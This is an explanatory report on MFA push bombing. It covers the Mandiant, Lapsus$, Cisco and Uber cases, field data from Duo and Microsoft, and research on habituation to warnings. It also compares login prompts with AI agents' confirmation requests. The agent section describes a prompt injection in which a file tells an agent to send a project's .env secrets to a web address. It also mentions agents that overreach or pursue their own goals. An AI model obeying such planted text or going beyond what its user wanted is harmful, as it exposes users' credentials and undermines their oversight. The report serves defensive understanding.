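# MFA Push Bombing and the Exploitation of Habitual Approval, from Logins to AI Agents

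## Login prompts and agents' confirmation requests

Push bombing, also called MFA fatigue, prompt bombing or push spray, is an attack on logins that people approve by phone. An attacker who already has someone's password tries to log in repeatedly, and each attempt sends a notification to the owner's phone asking them to approve the login. If the owner taps "approve" once, the attacker gets in. The attack exploits the person answering the prompts and involves no code-breaking. AI agents, which run commands and edit files on a user's behalf, send their users similar requests. Whether the same attack could work there depends on how closely those requests resemble login prompts.

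### A login approved by phone

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires users to give a second proof of identity, besides their password, when they log in. This can be something they have, such as a phone or hardware token, or a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. Passwords leak often, because people reuse them or type them into fake websites, and because intruders copy company records. With MFA, a thief who has only the password still lacks the second proof needed to log in.

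*Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), divides a login approved through a phone app into three steps. First, the user enters a user name and password on the login page. The identity service, which checks who is logging in, then signals the app on the user's phone to show a notification, the login prompt. Finally, the user accepts the prompt and the account opens on the computer.

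The service sends the prompt to the phone that the account's owner registered, so anyone with the password can make that phone buzz from anywhere, as often as the service allows.

The service checks the password first and sends a prompt only if the password is correct. A prompt that arrives while the owner is not logging in therefore suggests that somebody else has the password, which is why CISA advises organisations to investigate prompts that users deny. The University of Utah's *IT security tip* on unexpected prompts states outright that the criminal already knows the user name and password. In *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, Weinert (2022), who then directed identity security at Microsoft, draws the same conclusion from repeated prompts.

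An unexpected login prompt suggests that someone else has the user's password, but there are exceptions. Some applications renew idle sessions automatically, and Broadcom, which sells an MFA product called VIP, warns that this can send a prompt even when the user is away from the device. Passwordless sign-in is another exception. Microsoft's *Enable passwordless sign-in with Authenticator* describes a login in which the user types only a name before the phone shows an approval request, though the user must also enter a number from the login screen. The third exception is password resets. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2024) reported that attackers had flooded Apple customers with reset prompts, sending one man more than a hundred. The site found it could trigger such a prompt from Apple's reset page with an email address and the phone number on the account, without a password.

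Even when an unexpected login message does mean that someone else has the password, ordinary users may not realize it. Markert, Lassak and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications*, studied 229 people, one group of whom received an email about a login they had not made. The unexpected message confused them, and only 22% of those who should have changed their password did so, although the email contained everything they needed to work out what had happened. The figure doesn't carry over directly to login prompts, because the emails reported a login that had already gone through, and the account was for a supposed psychological test website that people may not have cared much about protecting.

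### What the user cannot see

Weinert uses the term "simple approval" to describe approving a login with a tap or a PIN, without using any information from the login screen. The PIN is some evidence that the right person is holding the phone, but the same PIN approves any login, including an attacker's.

A typical login prompt includes some details about the request. The University of South Dakota's *Unexpected Duo Push Notifications* includes a sample from Duo, a widely used MFA service, which shows the name of the application, a town, the time and the user's name, with buttons to deny and approve. According to the University of Houston's *What should I expect when I choose the Duo mobile push notification*, Android users can approve straight from the notification without seeing all of this. They have to slide it down to see the user name, the time and, if available, the location.

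The user cannot see which computer an approval will log in, or whose it is. Suppose an employee enters her password at 10:25, and an attacker in another city enters it in the same minute. Her phone receives two prompts for the same account and application. If the prompts show a location, the two may differ, but services estimate location from the computer's internet address, so an attacker who connects through a machine in her town can make that town appear on the prompt. Nothing on the phone links a prompt to the screen in front of her, so she has to assume that the login she approves is her own.

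The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) no longer accepts simple approval of login prompts. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of NIST's digital identity guidelines, calls for a short-lived secret that ties the approval on the phone to the particular login session, and the user has to carry that secret from one device to the other. NIST has also withdrawn a stricter method, in which the user compared a code on both screens before approving, because people could approve without comparing. Number matching also requires the user to transfer information between devices, by typing a number from the login screen into the app. Microsoft now turns it on by default for users of its Authenticator app.

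### How routine the approval is

The best recent measurements come from *DuoLungo* (Prapty and Tsudik, 2026), which analysed login records from August 2024 to April 2025 for 2,559 people at the University of California, Irvine, nearly all of them students. They logged in to a group of shared Linux computers with a password, and most then pressed "approve" or "deny" on a Duo prompt, which is simple approval in Weinert's sense.

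Prapty and Tsudik measured the time between the system accepting the password and recording the approval in 16,851 successful logins. The median was 6.89 seconds and the average was 9.29. Because a few very slow logins raised the average, they also calculated both figures without the slowest 5%. The median was then 6.67 seconds, and the average, which they present as their main result, was 7.82.

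Those seven or so seconds include the time it took for the notification to reach the phone and for the student to notice it, pick up the phone, perhaps unlock it, and press the button. The records don't separate these steps, so it's impossible to tell exactly how long anyone looked at the prompt, though in the typical case it can't have been long.

Out of 43,939 logins with a correct password, 1,913 (4.35%) failed at the Duo stage. Timeouts made up 84.89% of these failures, meaning that either the student did not respond within the one minute that the prompt stayed valid or the prompt never arrived. Users pressed "deny" 42 times, about once for every thousand correct passwords. Even if 42 different people did so, more than 98% of the participants never denied a login on this system during the nine months. The count does not show how many of the 42 denials were responses to real attacks and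 how many were accidental.

The study is of limited use here because Prapty and Tsudik set out to measure convenience, not vigilance, and did not stage attacks on the students. The participants were young and mostly studied computing, so older or less technical users may well be slower. The university had also not enabled a Duo option that remembers trusted devices and prompts less often. Of the 57 students who answered a follow-up survey, most used Duo once or twice a day, and about three quarters were content with the prompts or found them only somewhat inconvenient. Nearly every login prompt these users received was one they were meant to approve.

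### What an agent asks, and why

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands or sending messages. If a program crashes, a chatbot can explain why, but an agent can open the program's files, change a line, run the program again, read the new error and try something else. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the AI model proposes each action, and a surrounding program carries it out and passes the result back to the model.

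The surrounding program also determines when to ask the user for approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, this program enforces the permission rules regardless of what the model tries to do. Anthropic's basic rules require approval for running a command or changing a file, but not for reading one. In a confirmation request, the agent asks its user for permission before taking one such action.

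A developer asks an agent to fix something in a web application. Before checking that its change has broken nothing else, the agent shows an ordinary confirmation request. The developer sees a box with the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The developer can say yes, say yes and stop future prompts for this command, hand later decisions to an automatic check, or say no. The tests are the developer's own, and any colleague would run them at this point, so the developer says yes and goes back to work.

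Many requests are as harmless as this one, partly because the program sorts commands by fixed rules and asks for approval when the rules can't determine whether to run a command. Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking, but it asks about any command that it cannot fully parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters. For example, it runs `ps aux`, which lists running programs, without asking. It requests approval for `ps auxe` because the extra letter can make the command print settings in which developers often keep passwords and keys. A user who sees that request can read the whole command but still needs to know what the "e" does.

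The agent asks for confirmation because it acts with its user's access and can do damage with it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and go further than the user wanted in order to finish the task. It may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect. In an example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user told the agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it might have been somebody else's. The model may also pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said it was not seeing this in practice when it wrote the post. The fourth reason, prompt injection, is the only one that involves an attacker.

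In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads, to turn it from its user's task to the attacker's. Agents read a lot of text their users did not write, such as web pages, other people's code and the output of commands. The model receives both this material and the user's instructions as text, and can mistake one for the other. Anthropic gives the example of a file with a line telling the reader to send the project's `.env` file, where developers commonly store passwords and keys, to a web address "for validation". A person would probably find that odd, but an agent may try to do it. If the agent's program asks before running commands, the attempt reaches the user as one more confirmation request.

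In August 2026, an automatic check began to replace most of Claude Code's confirmation requests by default on several of Anthropic's plans, as the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced. In October, Anthropic said the same default would reach most of its Claude apps. Users can still choose to approve actions themselves, and Claude Code goes back to asking them if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

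### The two requests compared

A user answers both a login prompt and an agent's confirmation request with a quick yes or no. Approving the prompt lets whoever typed the password into the account, and approving the request lets a command run with the user's own access to files and services. Someone else may have typed the password, and a model chose the command, so the user has to judge from a few words on a screen whether the action is one they wanted.

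An agent's user has some advantages over someone answering a login prompt. The confirmation request shows the action itself, while a login prompt gives a few details about a login happening somewhere else. A plain yes also approves a single command rather than a whole session, although one command can do a lot of harm. But agents' users can face far more requests. The Irvine students mostly answered one or two prompts a day, while Anthropic writes of developers making "dozens or hundreds" of these decisions daily, often in the middle of other work, and approving nearly all of them. Refusing also has a drawback, because in the main conversation a no without a comment makes Claude Code stop what it was doing.

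The most obvious difference between login prompts and agents' confirmation requests is whether the user expects them. A login prompt that arrives when the user isn't logging in to anything is suspicious before they even read it. Someone working with an agent, however, expects it to ask for confirmation. If a prompt injection leads the agent to request something harmful, that request appears in the same box as a request to run the tests. Its timing gives the user no reason for suspicion, so any warning has to come from reading the command.

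## Push bombing and the 2022 Uber breach

Push bombing requires a stolen password and a service that accepts simple approval and keeps sending login prompts after the user has ignored or denied earlier ones. MITRE's *Multi-Factor Authentication Request Generation* (2022), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, covers attackers who bombard people with text messages and phone calls as well as app notifications. In the phone-call version, the service calls the user and asks them to press a key to approve the login.

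An attacker needs only one acceptance, so repeating a prompt improves the odds, although each prompt also risks discovery. Suppose someone has a 1% chance of accepting any single prompt they should refuse. If that chance stayed constant, the probability of at least one acceptance would be about 26% after thirty prompts (1 − 0.99³⁰) and about 63% after a hundred. In practice the chance changes, because after a few strange prompts one person may call the IT department, while another may just want the phone to stop buzzing.

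An attacker can also get in with a single prompt, without the repetition of push bombing, if it comes at the right moment. Cisco Talos' *From the field to the report and back again* (2026) suggests a training exercise in which an intruder logs in to a company's private network and an employee approves the prompt because they were already expecting one.

### Other attacks on logins

Password guessing happens before push bombing. In a password spray, for example, an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. A correct guess gives the attacker the password that push bombing requires. Wrong guesses normally trigger no prompt, so the account's owner doesn't see them. Some security companies call push bombing "push spray", which is easy to confuse with "password spray".

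In SIM swapping, the attacker gets a phone company to move the victim's number to a SIM card in the attacker's phone, which then receives login codes sent by text or voice call. The victim has nothing to approve or refuse. A login prompt usually goes to an app registered on a particular phone, so moving the number does not redirect it.

An attacker can also relay a login through a fake site. The victim types a password into what looks like the usual login page, and the fake site passes it to the real one. If the real site requires a code or sends a prompt, the victim enters the code or approves the prompt, and the attacker keeps the resulting session. Unlike most victims of push bombing, these victims are trying to log in when the request arrives.

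### The first reports

Jenkins, Hawley and colleagues (2021) gave one of the earliest public descriptions of push bombing in a single paragraph of *Suspected Russian Activity Targeting Government and Business Entities Around the Globe*, a long post about break-ins that their employer, the security company Mandiant, had investigated. In some of them, intruders who had a valid user name and password tried to log in several times in quick succession. The service sent an approval request to the user's device each time, and the intruders kept trying until the user accepted.

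In its coverage of the finding, the security news site The Record explained that people considered app prompts safer than codes sent by email or text because an attacker would need the victim's phone. The intruders Mandiant described got in without the phone because its owner approved the prompt.

Mandiant connected the activity in its post to the group behind the SolarWinds compromise, in which spies had reached many organisations through a software supplier. In May 2022 it classified that group as part of APT29, which works for Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. MITRE also lists APT29 as having used repeated login prompts. The original paragraph shows that capable spies used the method and that it sometimes worked. Mandiant did not report there how often it worked, how many victims or prompts there were, or why anyone accepted.

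The post also describes tools that would help anyone attempting push bombing. Jenkins and colleagues thought the intruders had probably obtained some login details from other criminals, who collected them with infostealers, malware that copies passwords and other login data from infected computers. Some victims had picked up this malware after visiting sites offering pirated software. The intruders also routed their connections through home internet addresses in the victim's country, using companies that pass traffic through ordinary people's phones. Mandiant was concerned that this made intruders hard to tell from normal users in the records. It would also make the location shown on a login prompt look less foreign.

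### Lapsus$ and Cisco

A group of young criminals soon showed that push bombing does not require a state's resources. The fullest public account of the group is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The Board brought together US officials and security experts from private companies to study major incidents. For this review it heard from nearly 40 organisations and individuals, though some known victims declined to take part.

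Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members in April 2022, mainly in the United Kingdom and Brazil, and some of them were teenagers. From late 2021 until late 2022 the group attacked dozens of well-known companies and government agencies. It stole source code, demanded payments that it rarely pursued, and polled its followers on Telegram about whom to attack next. The software flaws that Lapsus$ and similar groups exploited were well known and already had fixes. Much of the groups' success came from persuading employees to let them in.

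The Cyber Safety Review Board studied Lapsus$ together with other groups that shared its members and methods, because investigators had trouble telling them apart. The Board's description of push bombing therefore applies to the groups as a whole. Anvilogic's *MFA prompt bombing* states that Lapsus$ itself used push bombing and got into Microsoft that way, but it is a security vendor's second-hand summary of earlier reports and is weaker evidence than the Board's.

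According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the attackers sent employees repeated prompts until they approved one, sometimes late at night or at other inconvenient times. The detail about timing came from the FBI, and the Board said the attackers "possibly" chose such hours to make acceptance more likely. In a few cases, an attacker also messaged the employee directly, posed as the help desk and encouraged them to approve.

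Some attackers instead paid employees and contractors of the companies they targeted to hand over passwords or approve login prompts. In a login record, a bribed employee's approval would look the same as a deceived employee's. Better prompts would do little to prevent bribery, because the person approving already knows they are letting an attacker in.

One approved prompt could also give an attacker lasting access. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that some intruders registered their own devices for MFA once they were inside. They could then approve later prompts for that account themselves.

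Cisco, the network equipment maker, was also breached through push bombing in 2022. The Cyber Safety Review Board relied on Cisco's published account for several details of what such attackers do before and after logging in. The attackers first tried to connect through Tor, a network that hides where a user is, and in some instances switched to home internet addresses to look less suspicious. Once inside, they created a new administrator account with a tool built into Windows. They downloaded files that the Board describes as non-sensitive from an employee's account on the storage service Box. They also took employees' authentication data from Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many companies use to manage accounts.

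### The Uber breach

Uber announced on the evening of 15 September 2022 that it was responding to a security incident. By the next morning it was restoring internal tools it had shut down as a precaution. Uber's *Security update* (2022) gave a fuller explanation on 19 September, while the investigation was ongoing.

Uber thought the attacker had probably bought an external contractor's company password on the dark web, after malware on the contractor's personal device exposed it. The attacker then tried repeatedly to log in to the contractor's account. Each attempt sent the contractor a request to approve the login, which kept the attacker out until the contractor eventually accepted one.

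Uber does not say how many requests the contractor received, over what period, or why the contractor accepted one. It also does not say whether the contractor denied the early requests or left them unanswered, either of which would have blocked the login.

In a popular version of the story, the attacker also wrote to the contractor on WhatsApp, posing as company IT. That detail comes from what the attacker told other people, and Uber did not mention such a message in its statement. It could well be true, since the Review Board heard of attackers posing as the help desk in other cases, but a hacker describing his own break-in has reasons to embellish.

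From the contractor's account, the attacker reached several other employees' accounts, which gave elevated permissions in tools including G-Suite (Google's email and document service for companies) and Slack (a workplace chat service). Uber does not explain how the attacker got from one account to the others. The Cyber Safety Review Board's list of methods includes a possible explanation: powerful login details that someone had written into a script and left on a poorly secured shared drive. For this item, the Board cites an analysis of the Uber breach by the security company CyberArk. Uber does not mention the script in its statement.

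The attacker made the intrusion visible to employees by posting a message to a company-wide Slack channel and changing the settings of OpenDNS, a service that directs computers to websites, so that some internal sites showed a graphic image. In its statement, Uber said that its monitoring had let its teams identify the problem quickly, but not whether they noticed the intruder before the Slack message appeared.

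According to Uber, the attacker appeared to have downloaded some internal Slack messages and accessed or downloaded information from a tool its finance team used to manage invoices. The attacker could also open Uber's dashboard at HackerOne, where outside researchers report security flaws to the company. An unfixed flaw in those reports could have given the attacker another way in, but Uber said it had already fixed every flaw the attacker could have read about.

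Uber said it had not seen any access to the systems that run its apps, to users' accounts, or to the databases holding card numbers, bank details and trip histories. It had also found no changes to its code and no access to customer data stored with its cloud providers. These findings were provisional, coming only four days after the first announcement, and Uber had an interest in reassuring its customers. It did at least separate what it had established from what it was still examining, which included the downloads.

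The response was much more disruptive than the login that caused it. Uber blocked accounts or forced password resets, disabled internal tools, replaced the keys to many services and stopped all changes to its code. Employees had to prove their identity again before using the restored tools, and customer support slowed slightly. Uber also said it was strengthening its MFA policies but did not explain how.

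Uber believed the attacker was affiliated with Lapsus$. It said the group typically used similar techniques and had breached Microsoft, Cisco, Samsung, Nvidia and Okta that year. Uber gave no further evidence for the connection in its statement.

In the 2022 Uber breach, the attacker used a stolen password and push bombing to get into one contractor's account. The attacker did more damage with permissions gained afterwards, so tighter limits on access inside Uber might have contained the intrusion even after the contractor accepted the prompt.

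### What the Review Board found about logins

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the widely used forms of MFA were insufficient for most organisations or consumers. It was most critical of codes sent by text message or voice call, because SIM swapping defeats them. Lapsus$ offered up to $20,000 a week for access to phone companies to carry out these swaps. In one case it tried to take over the mobile accounts of people at the FBI and the US Department of Defense, but extra protections on those accounts stopped it.

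Login apps did better, even though attackers bombed their users with prompts. The Cyber Safety Review Board counted organisations that used app-based or token-based MFA among the most resilient, along with those that quickly detected suspicious account activity. The board grouped several kinds of app-based login together, so its finding does not show how well simple approval performed by itself. It does suggest that a company gains some protection by moving from text-message codes to an app, even one open to push bombing.

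One victim, whose attackers had obtained company passwords and got past its MFA, made changes that addressed push bombing more directly. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the company stopped sending login codes by text and gave employees a way to flag requests they suspected were false. It also stopped letting employees approve a login with just a tap, and instead required either a hardware device or a passcode shown on the login screen. The Board recommended that organisations in general adopt phishing-resistant login without passwords, so that attackers could not log in with stolen ones.

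### How common push bombing is now

Microsoft counted about 6,000 push-bombing attempts a day in 2022–2023. That number is out of date, partly because Microsoft has since made number matching the default in its own app.

More recent figures come from Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, which also investigates break-ins for customers. Its *Identity-based threats* (2025) reports that push bombing made up 22% of attacks against MFA in 2024. Only password spraying was more common, at 53%. Most of the rest was automated password guessing against remote-access services.

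The same review also reports that successful push bombing accounted for 16% of the MFA weaknesses in break-ins that Cisco Talos investigated. Talos calls this category "MFA exhaustion" after the attack, but investigators may not have established why each person accepted the request. Accounts without MFA, systems where it was only partly switched on and remote-access services that lacked it together made up 65% of the weaknesses.

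Neither percentage gives the chance that a push-bombing attempt will succeed. The 22% is a share of attacks and the 16% is a share of weaknesses in investigated cases, so dividing one by the other would not give it either. Companies call in investigators when something has gone wrong, so attempts that fail because an employee denies every prompt may never appear in such data. All these numbers come from one company, which sells the Duo login app and has a commercial interest in the subject.

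Cisco Talos' *Phishing and MFA exploitation* (2026) reports that nearly a third of "MFA spray" attacks in 2025 targeted the systems companies use to manage accounts and permissions. It does not define "MFA spray", but the defences it recommends, including lockouts and good password habits, suggest that much of this was password guessing. Help Net Security's *32% of top-exploited vulnerabilities are over a decade old*, a summary of the same research, gives the share as 30%, up from 24% in 2024. The 2024 review had used that 24% for MFA attacks in general, including password spraying. The newer figures therefore cannot show whether push bombing rose or fell.

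They do show growth in a different attack, in which someone registers the attacker's device for a victim's account. Cisco Talos reports that such cases rose by 178% in 2025, largely because callers tricked administrators into adding the devices. According to Help Net Security, administrators managed the registration in 77% of cases, and users managed it themselves in 12%. The attacker still needs someone to agree to something they should refuse, but once the device is registered, the attacker can approve every later login without help.

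Cisco Talos had described a case of this kind at a university with more than 100,000 users. The attacker already had passwords, probably from a data leak or a criminal who sold access, and emailed an administrator a link for activating a new device. A single click by the administrator added the attacker's device to the account, without a stream of prompts that might have raised suspicion. The attacker then read internal email and sent phishing messages to other people at the university.

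Attackers were still using push bombing in the spring of 2026. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q2 2026* (2026) found that attackers had abused logins in 65% of the cases it handled that quarter, up from 35% the quarter before. This category includes push bombing, relayed logins, stolen sessions, attackers' own devices and older login methods that skip MFA. Talos does not report a separate figure for push bombing, so the increase may have come mainly from the other methods. Phishing, often combined with relayed logins or other ways around MFA, was the most common way attackers got in that quarter.

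## Why people accept: habit, exhaustion and confusion

Accounts of push bombing usually record that someone accepted a login prompt, but not why. The reason matters because a defence that stops one kind of acceptance can be useless against another. For example, clearer information on the prompt may help an employee who mistakes the login for her own, but not one who knows it is someone else's and just wants her phone to stop buzzing.

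Habitual approval means accepting a request by routine, without judging it. Someone who has approved a prompt every working day for two years may press the button before asking herself whether she is logging in to anything. Habitual approval grows out of habituation, the weakening of a person's response to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence. A habituated person pays less attention to a prompt and could equally leave it unanswered, so inattention leads to acceptance only when she also has a routine of approving.

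People who accept out of exhaustion know or suspect that the request is wrong, but approve it to make the requests stop. The common name "MFA fatigue" is unfortunate because it implies this explanation, yet people use it for the attack whatever the victim was thinking.

An employee who accepts a request out of confusion has considered it and wrongly concluded that it is legitimate. She might think the prompt comes from her own login, an application renewing its session, or something the IT department is doing.

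These causes overlap in practice. Someone who glances at a prompt and vaguely assumes the login is hers is acting partly from habit and partly from confusion. Exhaustion is easier to separate, because an exhausted person might approve the prompt even if a colleague told her the login wasn't hers, while a confused person would then refuse it.

### What each reason predicts

If people approve out of habit, they should accept the first prompt they notice, within seconds, and mostly at hours when they normally log in. On the Irvine computers, half of the measured approvals came less than seven seconds after the password, and a habitual approval of an attacker's prompt would probably be about as quick. Further prompts would help the attacker only if the earlier ones went unseen. Four prompts in three minutes no longer resemble a normal login, and many people would start to wonder why they were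 getting them.

Exhaustion can't explain why someone accepts the first prompt, because no earlier prompts have worn them down. If exhaustion is the cause, the chance of acceptance should rise as prompts accumulate, and rise faster when they come close together or when the account owner wants to sleep. The clearest sign would be a string of denials followed by an approval, because someone who deliberately presses "deny" has already judged the request.

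When people accept out of confusion, the number of prompts matters less than whether they have an innocent explanation for them. A single prompt is enough if it arrives while the victim is logging in. It may also take thirty, if a supposed help desk only calls later to explain them, or if the victim decides that so many prompts must mean the app is broken. To identify confusion as the cause, an investigator would need to know what else was happening at the time, which a log of prompts doesn't record.

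Some cases in the Cyber Safety Review Board's report are easy to classify as habit, exhaustion or confusion. Employees who approved because a fake help desk told them to were confused. Prompts sent late at night suggest exhaustion, because few people are logging in at that hour and could mistake the prompt for their own, although someone half asleep can also press the wrong button. Employees who took money to approve fit none of the three categories. The intruders Mandiant described kept trying until the user accepted, which also suggests exhaustion, but Mandiant didn't say how many prompts they sent, and the user may have accepted the second one.

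It is harder to tell why the Uber contractor accepted. The contractor did not accept the early prompts, which counts against habit, but how strongly depends on whether the contractor denied them or let them time out, and Uber did not say which. If the contractor denied them, habit is a poor explanation, because the contractor had already judged requests just like the one that succeeded. If they timed out unseen, the accepted prompt could have been the first one the contractor saw, and habit remains possible. But it would be a bit of a coincidence to miss every prompt except the one approved by reflex, so exhaustion or confusion seems more likely.

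Choosing between those two depends largely on the WhatsApp message from a supposed IT employee, which is known only from the attacker's account. If the contractor received such a message and believed it, that was confusion. The message could also have worked because the contractor was exhausted, since a person worn down by prompts has a motive to believe anyone who explains them. Without the contractor's account, we can't tell from this case which defence would have stopped the attack.

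### Two figures from the field

In September 2022 Weinert wrote that about 1% of users in Microsoft's studies accept a simple approval request on the first try. He did not give the sample size, describe the users or explain how Microsoft arrived at the number, so it is best to treat it as an order of magnitude.

Even so, Microsoft's 1% accepted "on the first try", before repeated prompts could wear them down. They must therefore have accepted out of habit, out of confusion or by tapping the wrong button. Weinert wrote of "accidental approval", which could cover all three.

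Cisco Talos published a larger dataset that researchers at Duo had collected. It covers 15,000 push-bombing attacks on organisations around the world between June 2023 and May 2024. Users accepted 5% of them and ignored or reported the rest. Most users who accepted had received one to five prompts, and a very small number had received 20 to 50.

Within a single attack, most prompts came within 60 seconds of each other. Prompts also expired after 60 seconds, and attempts most often failed because nobody responded. At that pace, a burst of five prompts would last around four minutes. People can lose patience in that time, but it seems short for the prolonged pressure that the term "MFA fatigue" suggests. Habit and confusion better explain most of these acceptances, particularly those that came after one or two prompts.

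The timing of the attacks also supports this. In the United States, fraudulent prompts peaked sharply between 8 and 9 a.m. Eastern time, when many people log in for the day, with a smaller peak in the early evening. In Duo's *Cisco Talos: How Threat Actors Target MFA*, an interview about the data, Hazel Burton of Talos said that attackers send prompts at the start of the day because the prompts come "with more context" then. A busy person who has just opened a laptop expects a prompt. Burton guessed that the evening peak occurs because people are on their phones anyway and might approve a prompt by mistake.

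The chart counts prompts that attackers sent, though, not prompts that users accepted. It is decent evidence of what attackers believe, but showing that people are more likely to accept at 8:30 than at 3:00 would require the acceptance rate for each hour, which Talos did not report. Attackers might also prefer the morning because a strange login stands out less among thousands of ordinary ones.

Burton did not think bombardment had disappeared. She said some people still get 20, 30 or 50 prompts, and then "the easiest thing to do is go, fine." She is describing exhaustion, but this is her interpretation, and the data contain no interviews with victims.

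### What repetition adds

Push bombing rests on the assumption that another prompt gives the attacker another chance. Whether it does depends on why people accept.

If each prompt has a separate 1% chance of acceptance, in line with Microsoft's figure, the attacker's chance of success grows from 4.9% after five prompts to 63% after a hundred. If instead 1% of people accept every prompt and the other 99% never accept one, anyone who doesn't accept the first prompt never will, and sending another ninety-nine gains the attacker nothing.

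The table gives the chance of at least one acceptance under each assumption.

| Attack | Every prompt has a separate 1% chance | 1% of people always accept, the rest never |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one prompt | 1% | 1% |
| One person, 5 prompts | 4.9% | 1% |
| One person, 100 prompts | 63% | 1% |
| 100 people, one prompt each | 63% | 63% |

The bottom row explains much of how attackers behave. If they have enough stolen passwords, moving on to another person works under both assumptions and draws less attention than sending one person a hundred prompts. Talos thought that Duo's attackers were doing roughly this, sending one user a few prompts and then trying the next user if nothing happened. At Duo's rate of 5% per attack, an attacker who tried twenty employees of one company would have about a 64% chance that at least one accepted, assuming the employees respond independently.

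Neither assumption is realistic. People differ, and those who accept easily will tend to do so early, so later prompts go to a more careful group and the chance of acceptance per prompt falls as an attack goes on. Exhaustion raises that chance, so the true curve could drop after the first few prompts and climb again after the twentieth.

The match between Microsoft's and Duo's figures is almost certainly a coincidence, so combining them doesn't settle the matter. Microsoft found that 1% of users accepted the first prompt, and five separate 1% chances make 4.9%. Duo found that 5% of attacks succeeded, mostly within five prompts. But Weinert and Talos were describing different products and users, in different years, and Duo's attackers had chosen when to send their prompts. The 5% also covers attacks of every length, including those that stopped after a single prompt.

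The more basic problem is that Talos gave the number of prompts only for attacks that succeeded. If each prompt had an independent 1% chance of being accepted, 9,900 attacks of up to five prompts would produce about 485 acceptances. Another 100 attacks of up to fifty prompts would produce about 39, some 22 of them at the twentieth prompt or later. Fewer than one in twenty of all the successes would then have followed a bombardment. Someone who saw only the successes might conclude that bombardment hardly works, even though a person facing up to fifty prompts would be about eight times as likely to give in as a person facing up to five.

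If 5% of people accepted the first prompt they saw and nobody else ever accepted, 10,000 attacks would produce about 500 acceptances, again nearly all within five prompts. The totals in both this scenario and the previous one would look much like Duo's, although repeating prompts would barely help the attacker in this one and would help considerably in the other.

To tell these possibilities apart, we would need to know what share of people accept a given prompt, such as the tenth, after accepting none of the earlier ones. Microsoft's 1% is that share for the first prompt only. Duo's published figures don't include it for any particular prompt.

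### How people tune out warnings

Researchers can study habit more closely in the laboratory, where they can measure eye movements and brain activity. Almost all of this work concerns security warnings, such as a browser's message that a site may be dangerous, rather than login prompts. But warnings and prompts both interrupt people who are trying to do something else, and both are nearly always harmless to click through.

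People quickly get used to warnings. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) showed people warnings while an fMRI scanner tracked their brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Activity in the regions that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further with each later viewing.

A single session in a scanner can't show whether the effect lasts. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, therefore scanned 15 people and tracked their eyes at the same time of day on five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds apiece. Most showed warnings, and the rest showed ordinary software. Twenty of the warnings always looked the same, while another twenty changed between showings, for example by jiggling or appearing on a red background.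 The researchers had participants rate the severity of each warning to keep them engaged.

On the first day, participants made an average of 9.1 fixations, or pauses of the eye, on a warning while it was on the screen. By the fifth day, the average had fallen to 7.35. Attention partly recovered overnight, but only by about 0.37 fixations on average between one day's last viewing and the next day's first. The researchers also included images that participants had never seen, to separate habituation to the repeated images from tiredness.

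The people in the scanner looked less, but they had no decisions to make, so the experiment could not show whether they would give in. To test that, Vance and colleagues ran a three-week field experiment with 102 students who used their own Android phones. Every weekday, the students visited an app store, picked three apps out of ten, installed them and ranked them. The researchers had created the store, but the students believed that an unrelated company ran it.

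Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Some lists included one of four risky permissions, such as deleting the user's photos or charging purchases to their credit card. The students had instructions never to install such an app and had passed a quiz on which permissions were forbidden. The researchers also warned them that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

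Students refused 87% of the risky apps at the start and 64% after three weeks. Refusals fell from 87% to 55% among students randomly assigned to see warnings that always looked the same, but only to 76% among those assigned to see warnings that kept changing in appearance.

This took only about 70 warnings per student over the whole experiment, or fewer than five per weekday. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning that looked the same as before reduced the odds of a refusal by about 2.7%. Over 70 warnings, that takes someone who initially refuses 89% of risky apps down to about 55%. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of a refusal, although that estimate is very imprecise.

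Habituation may not be the only reason the students accepted. After three weeks without deleted photos or strange charges, they may have concluded, correctly, that the risky apps were harmless. Refusing also took effort, since they had to find another app. Asked afterwards how much the risky permissions concerned them, they gave an average answer of 6 on a scale of 1 to 7. Some may well have noticed the permission, disliked it and installed the app anyway to get the task over with, which is closer to exhaustion than to habit.

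The gap between the two groups is harder to explain away, because the only planned difference was the look of the warning. Both groups had the same instructions, the same risks and the same effort to avoid, and the permissions came from the same lists. If the students had just learned that the apps were harmless, a new background or animation shouldn't have kept so many of them refusing. So inattention to a familiar box probably caused at least a good part of the decline.

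Vance and colleagues also reviewed earlier experiments that support the same conclusion. In one, by Krol and colleagues, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and more than half of those later said this was because they saw warnings every day. In another, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialog many times in quick succession and then changed its text. Only 14% noticed the change immediately.

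How far this applies to logins is uncertain. Students in the app-store experiment should have refused about a third of the warnings, so they had regular practice in refusing. People who use login prompts get almost no such practice, which might make habitual approval worse than the app-store figures suggest. But an unexpected login prompt is also stranger than a permission list during an installation, which might make people more suspicious of it.

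### Harmless notifications and dangerous ones

Someone who sees only two login prompts a day could still become habituated to them, because phones and computers show many other prompts. In an analysis of 40,191 Android users, the average was about 26 notifications a day. If habituation to trivial prompts carries over to others that look similar, people could pay too little attention to a rare and important one.

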